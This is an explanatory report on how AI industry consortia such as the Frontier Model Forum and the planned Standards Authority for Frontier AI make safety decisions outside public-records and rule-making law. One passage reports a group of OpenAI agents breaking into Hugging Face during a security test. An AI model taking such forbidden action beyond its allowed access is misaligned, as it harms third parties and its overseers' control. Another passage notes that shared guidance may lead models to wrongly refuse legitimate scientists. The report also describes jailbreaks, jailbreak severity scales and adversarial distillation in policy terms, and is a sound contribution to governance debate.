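# AI Industry Consortia and Public Accountability: Who Decides on AI Safety, and Who Can See the Decisions

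## What are AI industry consortia, and what does it mean to call them hidden hubs?

An AI industry consortium is a private body through which competing companies pool money, share information or write rules together to address a common problem in AI, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or how to label a machine-made image. Six technology companies founded one of the earliest, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. The consortium most closely tied to the most powerful systems is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety and security of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The companies that build these models are called frontier developers.

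Some of them now want to go further. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body that would resemble the US regulator of brokers, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest.

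AI industry consortia raise a question of public accountability. When a government agency sets a safety rule, the law usually requires it to consult the public, explain its decision and release its records on request. Companies that decide the same matter among themselves may have none of these obligations.

### Four kinds of body, and what each can make a company do

An industry consortium can hold a company only to what the company promised on joining, and those promises tend to be modest. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a new member commits to take part in workshops and to pay toward the Forum's work for at least three years. A member that dislikes the arrangement can leave, losing only access to what the other members share with each other.

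A standards organisation is a body, usually private, that writes technical specifications which companies, courts or governments then use. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025), legal scholars who favour private standards as a way to govern AI, distinguish technical standards, such as a common file format or test procedure, from management standards, which set out how a firm should organise itself to handle risk. Both kinds are voluntary, and a standards organisation cannot itself make a company adopt them. Compulsion comes from a customer who writes the standard into a contract, a court that treats it as the measure of reasonable care, or a legislature that cites it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement, while a company that does not must demonstrate compliance by other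 means.

A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its own members, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. Its power over a company depends on whether that company can do business without being a member. In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. Without such a law, a self-regulatory organisation is closer to a consortium with a rule book. The planned AI body is modelled on FINRA, but its founders have not set out its enforcement powers, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

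A shared infrastructure network is a database, exchange or technical system that several organisations contribute to and rely on, and that a separate body runs. A credit bureau is a familiar example. Lenders send it their customers' repayment records and consult the pooled file before they lend. The bureau doesn't give lenders orders, but a lender that wants the file has to take it in the bureau's format and with its mistakes, and one mistake can affect a borrower at many lenders at once. Lenders accept these terms because doing without the file would be worse for them.

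One body can belong to more than one of these kinds. Mueller and Yoo treat industry consortia as standards organisations whose participants are mostly companies. A body of any kind can also become a coordination hub, which many organisations rely on when making decisions, so that what it settles shapes what all of them do. Whether a body is a hub depends on whether organisations follow its decisions, not on its legal form. A consortium with six members and no power to punish would be a hub if every member followed its advice.

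### The main AI bodies

| Body | Began | Members | Legal form | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | US non-profit, 501(c)(6) | Issue briefs, technical reports, an agreement to share information on threats |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Over 100 companies, charities, universities and media organisations | US non-profit, 501(c)(3) | Guidance and reports, including a framework for synthetic media |
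| MLCommons | 2020 | More than 125 companies, academics and other members | US non-profit, 501(c)(6) | Benchmarks of AI speed, safety and security |
| Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) | 2021 | Technology and media companies, in tiers | Project of a US 501(c)(6) non-profit | Content Credentials, a standard for recording where a file came from |
| NIST AI Consortium | 2024 | Companies, non-profits, state and local governments | No separate body; each member signs a research agreement with a US agency | Methods for testing and measuring AI systems |
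| CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 | 2021 | Experts whom national standards bodies send | Joint committee of two private European associations | Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act |

Under the US tax code, a 501(c)(6) is a business league, a non-profit that serves a line of business, and a 501(c)(3) is a charity. The distinction affects who funds and who governs a consortium. According to its *Our mission* page, the Frontier Model Forum is funded by fees from its member firms, has an operating board made up of their representatives, and does not lobby. The Partnership on AI's bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Those directors approve the general strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. Companies still supplied 53% of its revenue, and philanthropy the other 47%, according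 to its annual report for 2025 (Partnership on AI, 2026).

Entry rules differ as much as funding does. The Forum admits only firms that can show the ability to build or deploy frontier models at scale. They must also have published guidelines for assessing the risks and have review processes that could delay a release. MLCommons, on its *Our Members* page, invites all companies, researchers, non-profits and governments to join, and lets academics and small startups join for free. C2PA has at least two tiers, general membership and a steering committee. Its founders were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all joined the steering committee during 2024, according to C2PA's *News* page. TikTok moved from general membership to the committee in July 2026, which C2PA (2026) said would let the company help guide technical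 development.

Unlike the others, the NIST consortium is convened by a government agency. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the US Commerce Department that houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The consortium began in early 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and in May 2026 NIST renamed it and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST, and NIST requires it to name every individual who takes part, even informally or briefly.

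Several companies belong to more than one of these consortia. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and C2PA's steering committee. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, names all three as members of the NIST consortium, and MLCommons, in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, lists people from all three in its working group on risk. The Forum itself joined the NIST consortium as a founding member, according to its announcement, *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. This overlap makes coordination easy, but it does not establish that anyone makes important decisions in these consortia.

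### What open-government law gives a citizen

Two branches of law let ordinary people see and challenge government decisions. One is public-records law, which lets anyone request documents that government holds. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, a person can write to a federal agency and describe the records they want, without giving a reason. The agency normally has twenty working days to respond. It may withhold material only under listed exemptions, including those for trade secrets and classified information. If it refuses, the requester can go to court, where the agency has to justify the refusal.

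Administrative law governs how government bodies make decisions. In the United States, its core is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and the main procedure for making rules that bind the public is notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may comment on it. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones, and publish the final rule with its reasons before the rule takes effect. A person harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down, and the court will do so if the agency's reasoning does not hold up.

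Together the two branches give a citizen a right to documents, advance notice, a chance to comment, a statement of reasons, and review by a judge. In the European Union, citizens and residents can likewise request documents from the Commission, Parliament and Council, and EU institutions must state reasons for their legal acts. None of this guarantees a good rule. U.S. agencies can skip notice and comment in emergencies and for nonbinding guidance, and they often answer records requests late.

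Suppose someone has to decide how much biological skill an AI model can have before it becomes too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. If a US agency set that threshold by a binding rule, a biologist who thought it too high could read the draft, object, receive an answer, request the agency's correspondence with the companies and perhaps join a lawsuit. If frontier developers agreed on the same threshold in a private meeting, the biologist would have those rights only if a law extended them to the meeting. The industry is already discussing such thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum published an issue brief titled *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* in May 2025.

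### What the "hidden hub" claim says

To call an industry consortium a hidden hub is to make four claims at once, and any of them could be true while another is false:

1. Members make consequential decisions inside the body, and do more there than compare notes.
2. The law of open government does not reach those decisions.
3. Members tilt the decisions toward their own interest.
4. The public ends up worse off than it would be under a realistic alternative.

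A consortium's decisions are consequential if they change what companies do. A brief matters if it leads companies to run different tests, delay a release or warn each other of a danger they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If every member would have done the same things anyway, the consortium has only written down common practice, which may be useful but hardly shows that it has power. Formal authority is a poor guide to influence, since a whole industry can follow a voluntary recommendation and a binding rule can go unenforced.

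"Hidden" describes the decisions, since the bodies themselves can be well known. Every body in the table has a public website. MLCommons's tax filings, reproduced on ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* page, show that it took in $7.8 million in 2024, spent $8.2 million and had Peter Mattson as its president. Its safety benchmark sorts hazards into 12 categories, but no tax filing would show which categories the working group considered and dropped, or who argued for dropping them. To hold a body accountable for a decision, outsiders need to see the options, the objections and the reasons early enough to speak up. A body may choose to publish all of that, so the legal claim is only that nobody outside can insist on it.

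The charge that members tilt decisions is a charge of capture, meaning industry influence that turns a rule or rule-making body toward the industry's interest and against the public's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, counts an outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. Influence alone is not capture, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold, and a company may press for a rule that benefits everyone. Capture can produce rules too strict for newcomers to meet or too weak to burden incumbents.

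The idea is hard to apply to a consortium for two reasons. First, Wei and colleagues had government policy in mind, and treated private regulators as one of several intermediaries through which companies can influence it, alongside think tanks, academics and the media. In a consortium, companies already take part in the decisions, so showing that they influenced the result proves very little. The case for capture depends on showing that the result serves the public badly. Second, people disagree about what would serve the public well. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview, 15 out of 17.

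The comparison with a realistic alternative is easy to forget and probably the hardest to settle. Mueller and Yoo cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it the "nirvana" fallacy to reject an arrangement because it falls short of an ideal that nobody can reach. An open, expert, fast-moving and well-funded public agency would be a better place to set safety thresholds than a private consortium. But the alternative might be a slow agency, no rule at all, or each frontier developer deciding alone, where citizens have no more right to see the minutes than they do in a consortium. It might also be a single dominant firm. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running calculations on its chips, which became the industry standard for training AI models without any committee, because developers adopted it.

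The comparison does not always favour the consortium. A private body that works tolerably well can remove the pressure to create a public one, and it should then be compared with the agency or statute that might otherwise have existed. Members who sincerely aim at the public good could also cause harm by setting a threshold in the wrong place, and the error could remain for years because nobody outside had the documents to find it.

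## What do AI companies already decide through the Frontier Model Forum and shared technical systems?

The Frontier Model Forum is much smaller than the companies that fund it. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards for frontier AI safety and security, to advance the science behind them, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on severe risks to public safety, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks.

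The 2025 report lists the board, which has one person from each member: Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Sasha Baker of OpenAI. Four of the six have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the Forum under the board. Neither the annual report nor the Forum's mission page gives the number of staff.

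The Frontier Model Forum's entry test changes as the technology advances. Its mission page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum says it made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies can contribute. Even so, no company has joined since Amazon and Meta did in May 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers remain outside.

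The Forum also influences research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that its four founding members and several philanthropies set up in 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Forum now runs the fund directly. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Tests like this affect safety decisions because a company that adopts one also adopts its designers' view of which skills are dangerous.

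### From shared practice to shared thresholds

The Forum had issued 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its *Publications* page. Most describe methods, such as how to run a safety evaluation, but two from 2025 come closer to policy. One of them, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, describes what the annual report calls an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological skill may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum drew on a working group that met every two months and included biosafety experts from outside the member firms.

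*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published two months earlier, sorts the results of biological safety tests into those companies should make public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Companies have good reason to keep some results private, since a detailed account of what a model can do with a pathogen might help an attacker. But companies that follow the brief also decide how much outsiders can learn about the dangers of their products, using criteria that the companies drew up together.

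Neither brief is binding. The word "consensus" could mean that members moved their thresholds closer together or only that the Forum wrote down existing practice, and the Forum has published nothing that would let an outsider determine which.

### How the information-sharing agreement works

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had already tried a simpler version when Anthropic published several "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards) and the Forum alerted researchers at the other firms.

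The Forum's descriptions give the following outline:

1. A member finds something that fits one of three categories. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data. *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and can include details of the people behind them. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's capacity to act on its own.
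2. The member decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary.
3. The material goes to other members through a confidential channel, which the Forum designed to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. At the start only members could take part.
4. Recipients may use it for nine purposes, all concerned with safety or security. These include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and writing internal policies. They can also use it to make training data that fixes a known safety gap.
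5. Some of what members learn leaves the circle in another form, as general guidance or as tools for selected outsiders.

The nine purposes come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether a sender may choose its recipients, who would settle a dispute, or what would happen to a member that used the material to improve a product.

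The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* on the first year, published in February 2026, reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The update gives no count of exchanges and no example of a danger that a member averted. The claim may well be true, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but the only evidence for it comes from the Forum, which runs the channel.

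According to the update, the Forum also used the shared material to write "emerging practice documents" on how models should respond to dual-use prompts, and to build datasets for testing the responses. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve either a legitimate user or an attacker, such as a virologist's question about growing a virus. If members adopt the same guidance, a scientist whom one model wrongly refuses may get the same refusal from the next, and would have no way of knowing that the companies had worked from a common document. The Forum said in February that it would share more about these resources later in the year. It also plans to extend the agreement to other frontier developers and to share tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

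### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which firms learn from one another before anything has gone badly wrong. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, usually because a law requires it after certain defined events. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage.

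Suppose a developer discovers that a jailbreak makes its model write working attack code. Describing the technique to other developers is information sharing, notifying a government agency is incident reporting, and blocking the technique or taking the model offline is incident response. The developer can do any one of these without the others.

The Forum argues that companies should generally share near misses and other minor warnings voluntarily, and that a reporting law should cover only events above a clear threshold. It adds that sharing information should not itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then hold information back. This is plausible, since an engineer will describe an embarrassing mistake more freely to a peer than to a regulator, and an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. The rule would also benefit the Forum's members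 by keeping most early warnings among the companies and out of government files. Whether it is worth limiting the government's access in this way depends on how much less companies would otherwise share, and the Forum's brief offers no evidence on that.

Meserole (2026) made a related request in *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to Congress in June 2026. It asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows firms to tell each other, and on when sensitive information they volunteer to agencies could become public.

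### The model-copying case

By April 2026, companies were using the channel for a commercial dispute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models' abilities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. The Forum had published a brief on the practice, *Adversarial Distillation*, in February.

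Distillation means training one model to answer as a stronger one does, using the stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The companies call this adversarial when someone does it on a very large scale and in breach of their terms of service. In February Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. No single company sees the whole of such an operation, so a pattern that one company spots could help another find the same network among its customers.

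The companies' safety argument is that copying a model transfers its abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that a rival state could use a copied model against the United States, and that once a developer releases such a model openly, criminals can use it without any safeguards. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, takes a similar view and welcomes the arrangement as a strong first step.

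The commercial reading starts from the fact that copying also costs the companies money, since a competitor that learns from Claude's answers avoids some of the expense of building a similar model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation is not theft in the usual legal sense, because the copier never takes the model or its code and sees the same kind of output as any customer. The practice is also common. Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's. Sokhansanj warns that broad measures against distillation could protect the leading companies from legitimate competition, including from makers of open models, while those companies keep learning from other people's work.

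The evidence on safety is limited. Of the three Chinese developers that Anthropic named, DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million. Yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful, so Sokhansanj thinks copying may contribute less than the companies fear. He proposes that CAISI, the government's testing centre, study whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

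Sokhansanj nonetheless supports letting the companies share information about fraudulent accounts, with guidance on antitrust. Critics and defenders of the arrangement therefore agree on its core, which is a strong point in its favour. They disagree about less clear cases. The agreement's category of threats covers unauthorised access, a term that fits an account opened under a false name better than it fits a university laboratory or a small American company that pays for its account and then trains a model on the answers. If the companies shared the names of such customers, one that breached a single firm's terms could lose access to three of the leading models. The brief that the Forum published a month after the news broke sets out no procedure for a customer whom a member has wrongly flagged.

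### A common scale for jailbreaks

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, describes how a dispute over one jailbreak took a widely used model offline in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed its safeguards and extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off public access altogether. Anthropic described the flaw as potentially narrow, while the administration relied on what it called a highly credible partner. There was no agreed way to measure who was right. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement, but CNAS's account doesn't describe the Forum's channel playing any role.

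After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had worked on with partner companies. The scale scores each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily it can be found. The total score places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it.

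Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The rating therefore depends on a judgement about which tools attackers already have.

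The Forum then released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported on it in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* and likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Its four categories (capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery) match those in Anthropic's draft almost one for one. The Forum did not credit that draft in its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, in which executives from every member except Meta endorsed the framework.

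This framework looks more like a future rule than anything else the Forum has published. It is meant to help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first. If governments adopt it too, it could influence whether a model stays on the market. The planned self-regulator could also build it into rules for its members. The framework is still preliminary, and the Forum is testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

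The Forum is accepting comments from anyone until 21 December 2026, and promises to review them with its members and use the relevant ones. Critics can object before the next version, but they have no right to an answer or to court review, as they would with an agency's rule. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and rate their severity. The measures CNAS proposes overlap heavily with the Forum's, so the main choice is who applies the scale and who checks the result.

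### Choices built into shared systems

Companies can also settle a safety question by building their answer into a technical system that others adopt. People who rely on the system then follow that choice without agreeing to it, and often without noticing.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark grades the safety of AI models. Testers send a model thousands of prompts covering 12 hazards, and a group of other AI models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons then compares the model's failure rate with that of openly available reference models. In the first version, released in December 2024, a model earned "Good" if its failure rate was between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference models. "Good" thus meant about as safe as the models MLCommons had chosen for comparison, and a hospital that required the grade in its supplier contracts would be relying on that choice.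 MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass, which makes the grades more reliable but harder for outsiders to check.

C2PA decides whom to trust. Its Content Credentials attach a signed record of origin and edits to an image or video. Software that reads the record checks the signature against a list of approved certificate issuers. If the signer's certificate does not trace back to that list, the software may confirm that the record is unaltered but will not treat the signer as trusted. In 2025 C2PA opened a programme through which makers of cameras and software can show that their products qualify.

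The list protects viewers from forgers who sign their own work, but it also disadvantages honest makers of small tools who cannot afford to qualify. Cutting off a signer can affect many people at once. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign an image it had not genuinely captured. Nikon itself decided to suspend the service and revoke the certificates it had issued for that model, which affected every photographer who had relied on them.

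Agent protocols are shared standards that let AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks through other software, use tools and exchange messages with each other. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google had given its own Agent2Agent protocol to the Linux Foundation earlier that year. Paying members fill most seats on the fund's board, which controls the budget, while technical maintainers decide what goes into each protocol.

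Those maintainers make safety decisions through the wording of the Model Context Protocol. Its 2025 versions recommend, but do not require, that a person be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, so software that lets an agent act unsupervised can still comply. The maintainers work largely in public, and anyone can read proposed changes and argue against them online. Critics can therefore see more of the reasoning than they can with the Forum's working groups, but they still have no right to an answer.

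### An earlier case: fingerprints of terrorist content

Technology companies have shared safety information through a private body before. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 fingerprints.

When a company finds a video that breaks its own rules and fits GIFCT's definition, its software turns the video into a fingerprint, a short string of characters that an identical or nearly identical copy would also produce. The company adds the fingerprint and a label to the database. Other members compare new uploads with it, and a match alerts them to a likely copy. Each member decides what to do next, but a company with few moderators has good reason to trust the match, because the database is meant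 to reduce the work of checking every case by hand.

People whose posts are removed can appeal to the platform, but they have no right of appeal to GIFCT and may never learn that a shared fingerprint was involved. Outsiders cannot inspect the entries, because a fingerprint does not reveal the picture it was made from. In 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels". She accepted that companies sometimes need to cooperate, but objected to their doing so without independent scrutiny.

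GIFCT did commission an outside review of its effects on human rights, which the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out in 2021. The consultancy warned that a definition built around the United Nations' list of terrorist groups had concentrated attention on Islamist content, and it urged GIFCT to widen the definition and be more open. GIFCT broadened its categories that year to include material such as attackers' manifestos. The outside review therefore changed the rules, but it came several years after the database began and happened only because GIFCT chose to commission it.

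Outsiders cannot tell how many entries in GIFCT's database are wrong, but a case at Meta gives some idea of how an error can persist. Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to its internal bank of banned images, and its systems then removed the cartoon wherever users posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Their appeals restored individual posts, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, took up the case in 2022. The Board found the problem because it could demand answers from Meta. No outside body has that power over GIFCT's database, or over the signs of copying that AI companies now exchange.

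### What each body publishes

| Body | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members, board, total revenue, grants, briefs and reports, a summary of the sharing agreement, the jailbreak framework | The agreement's text, what members exchanged and how often, staff numbers, the arguments behind its thresholds |
| MLCommons | Hazard categories, grading method, practice prompts, tax filings | The official test prompts, the exact system that judges the answers |
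| C2PA | Technical specification, list of trusted issuers, entry requirements, products that qualified | Steering committee discussions, applications that failed |
| Agent-protocol foundations | Specifications, code, proposed changes and much of the debate about them | Most board discussions of money and membership |
| GIFCT | Members, definition of eligible content, totals by category | The images and videos behind the fingerprints, how many posts members removed by mistake because of a match |

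## What would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI decide, and who would oversee it?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, would write standards for how AI companies test their models, report accidents and choose auditors. The existing Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, advises its members and passes warnings between them. The three companies first wanted SAFA to be under federal supervision, but in about ten weeks the plan changed to a private body without it. Most of the arguments for such a body still assume federal supervision.

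### How a federal plan became a private one

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a US standards body similar to FINRA, the brokerage self-regulator. The federal government would oversee it, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

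The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

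Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a stronger regulator, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

On 17 July, news broke that the Trump administration was considering a plan close to Hassabis's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that supervises securities markets. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. The legal explanation for choosing the SEC is that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority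 to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them (Fortune, 2026).

The companies had their own reason to like the plan, since a standing body with published tests would be more predictable than the government's interventions. In June the government had imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these interventions excessive. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's proposal.

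The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

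The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks when Amodei called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Trump dismissed the fears behind the calls for a slowdown as a hoax. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping each other on safety and said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). On 24 September the companies were reported to be going ahead without government oversight.

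The companies had asked for federal oversight and the administration did not provide it, which weakens the suspicion that they designed SAFA to avoid government oversight. But this doesn't explain all their later choices, because a private body can publish its drafts, take comments and give outsiders seats on its board without being legally required to. The reports don't indicate whether SAFA would do these things.

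### Confirmed, reported and undecided

Most of what the public knows about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in late September 2026, and the working group may have settled some points since then.

| Point | Standing in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working together on a standards body | OpenAI confirmed it publicly |
| The idea comes from Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI confirmed it publicly |
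| Name, launch date and lack of government oversight | Unnamed sources only |
| Role in testing, incident reporting and certifying auditors | Unnamed sources only |
| Who may join, and whether anyone must | Undecided |
| Whether SAFA would test models itself | Working group still discussing it |
| How it would divide work with CAISI, the government's testing centre | Undecided |
| What it could do to a company that breaks its rules | The founders have not said |

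The working group has also discussed who might lead the authority. The names in 李's summary include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group has considered Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Some of these people had not been formally approached. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

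No agency would oversee SAFA, so its leaders would be the main check on its founders. Their independence would depend more on who could dismiss them and who set their budget than on their reputations, and it is not known who would have either power.

### What each function would settle, and for whom

SAFA would support tests by outside parties before a company deploys a model. If the tests are good, the public would gain most, because someone other than the developer would look for dangers in time to fix them. The founders would gain a predictable process and a large say in what counts as passing. Smaller companies could lose if the tests are expensive or slow, since a large company can spread the cost over many more customers.

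The effect on CAISI is harder to predict. Some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they want SAFA to run additional tests. That could increase the scrutiny a model receives, but it could also draw scarce testers away from the government or give officials a reason not to expand CAISI. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer whose model did badly would eventually be unable to deploy it in the United States. A private SAFA could perhaps expel the company or publish the result, but it could not keep the model off the market by itself.

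SAFA would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Reports on SAFA omit an important detail, which is who would receive this information. During a security test in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models and code. A SAFA rule could determine whether a company must report such an event, how quickly, and whether the report goes to the victim, the government, the public or only to other members.

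Other developers would learn from any of these arrangements. A rule that kept reports among members would help a company that had an embarrassing incident but hurt the people affected. The Forum argued in May for keeping most early warnings in voluntary channels. If SAFA took the same view, the founders could cite a common practice when a legislature proposed something stricter.

SAFA would set the qualifications that independent auditing firms and individual auditors must meet. Today anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so a test of competence would help customers and regulators who cannot judge auditors' work themselves. Auditors who qualified would gain a market. OpenAI and Anthropic already choose their own outside evaluators and are developing their own audit systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026).

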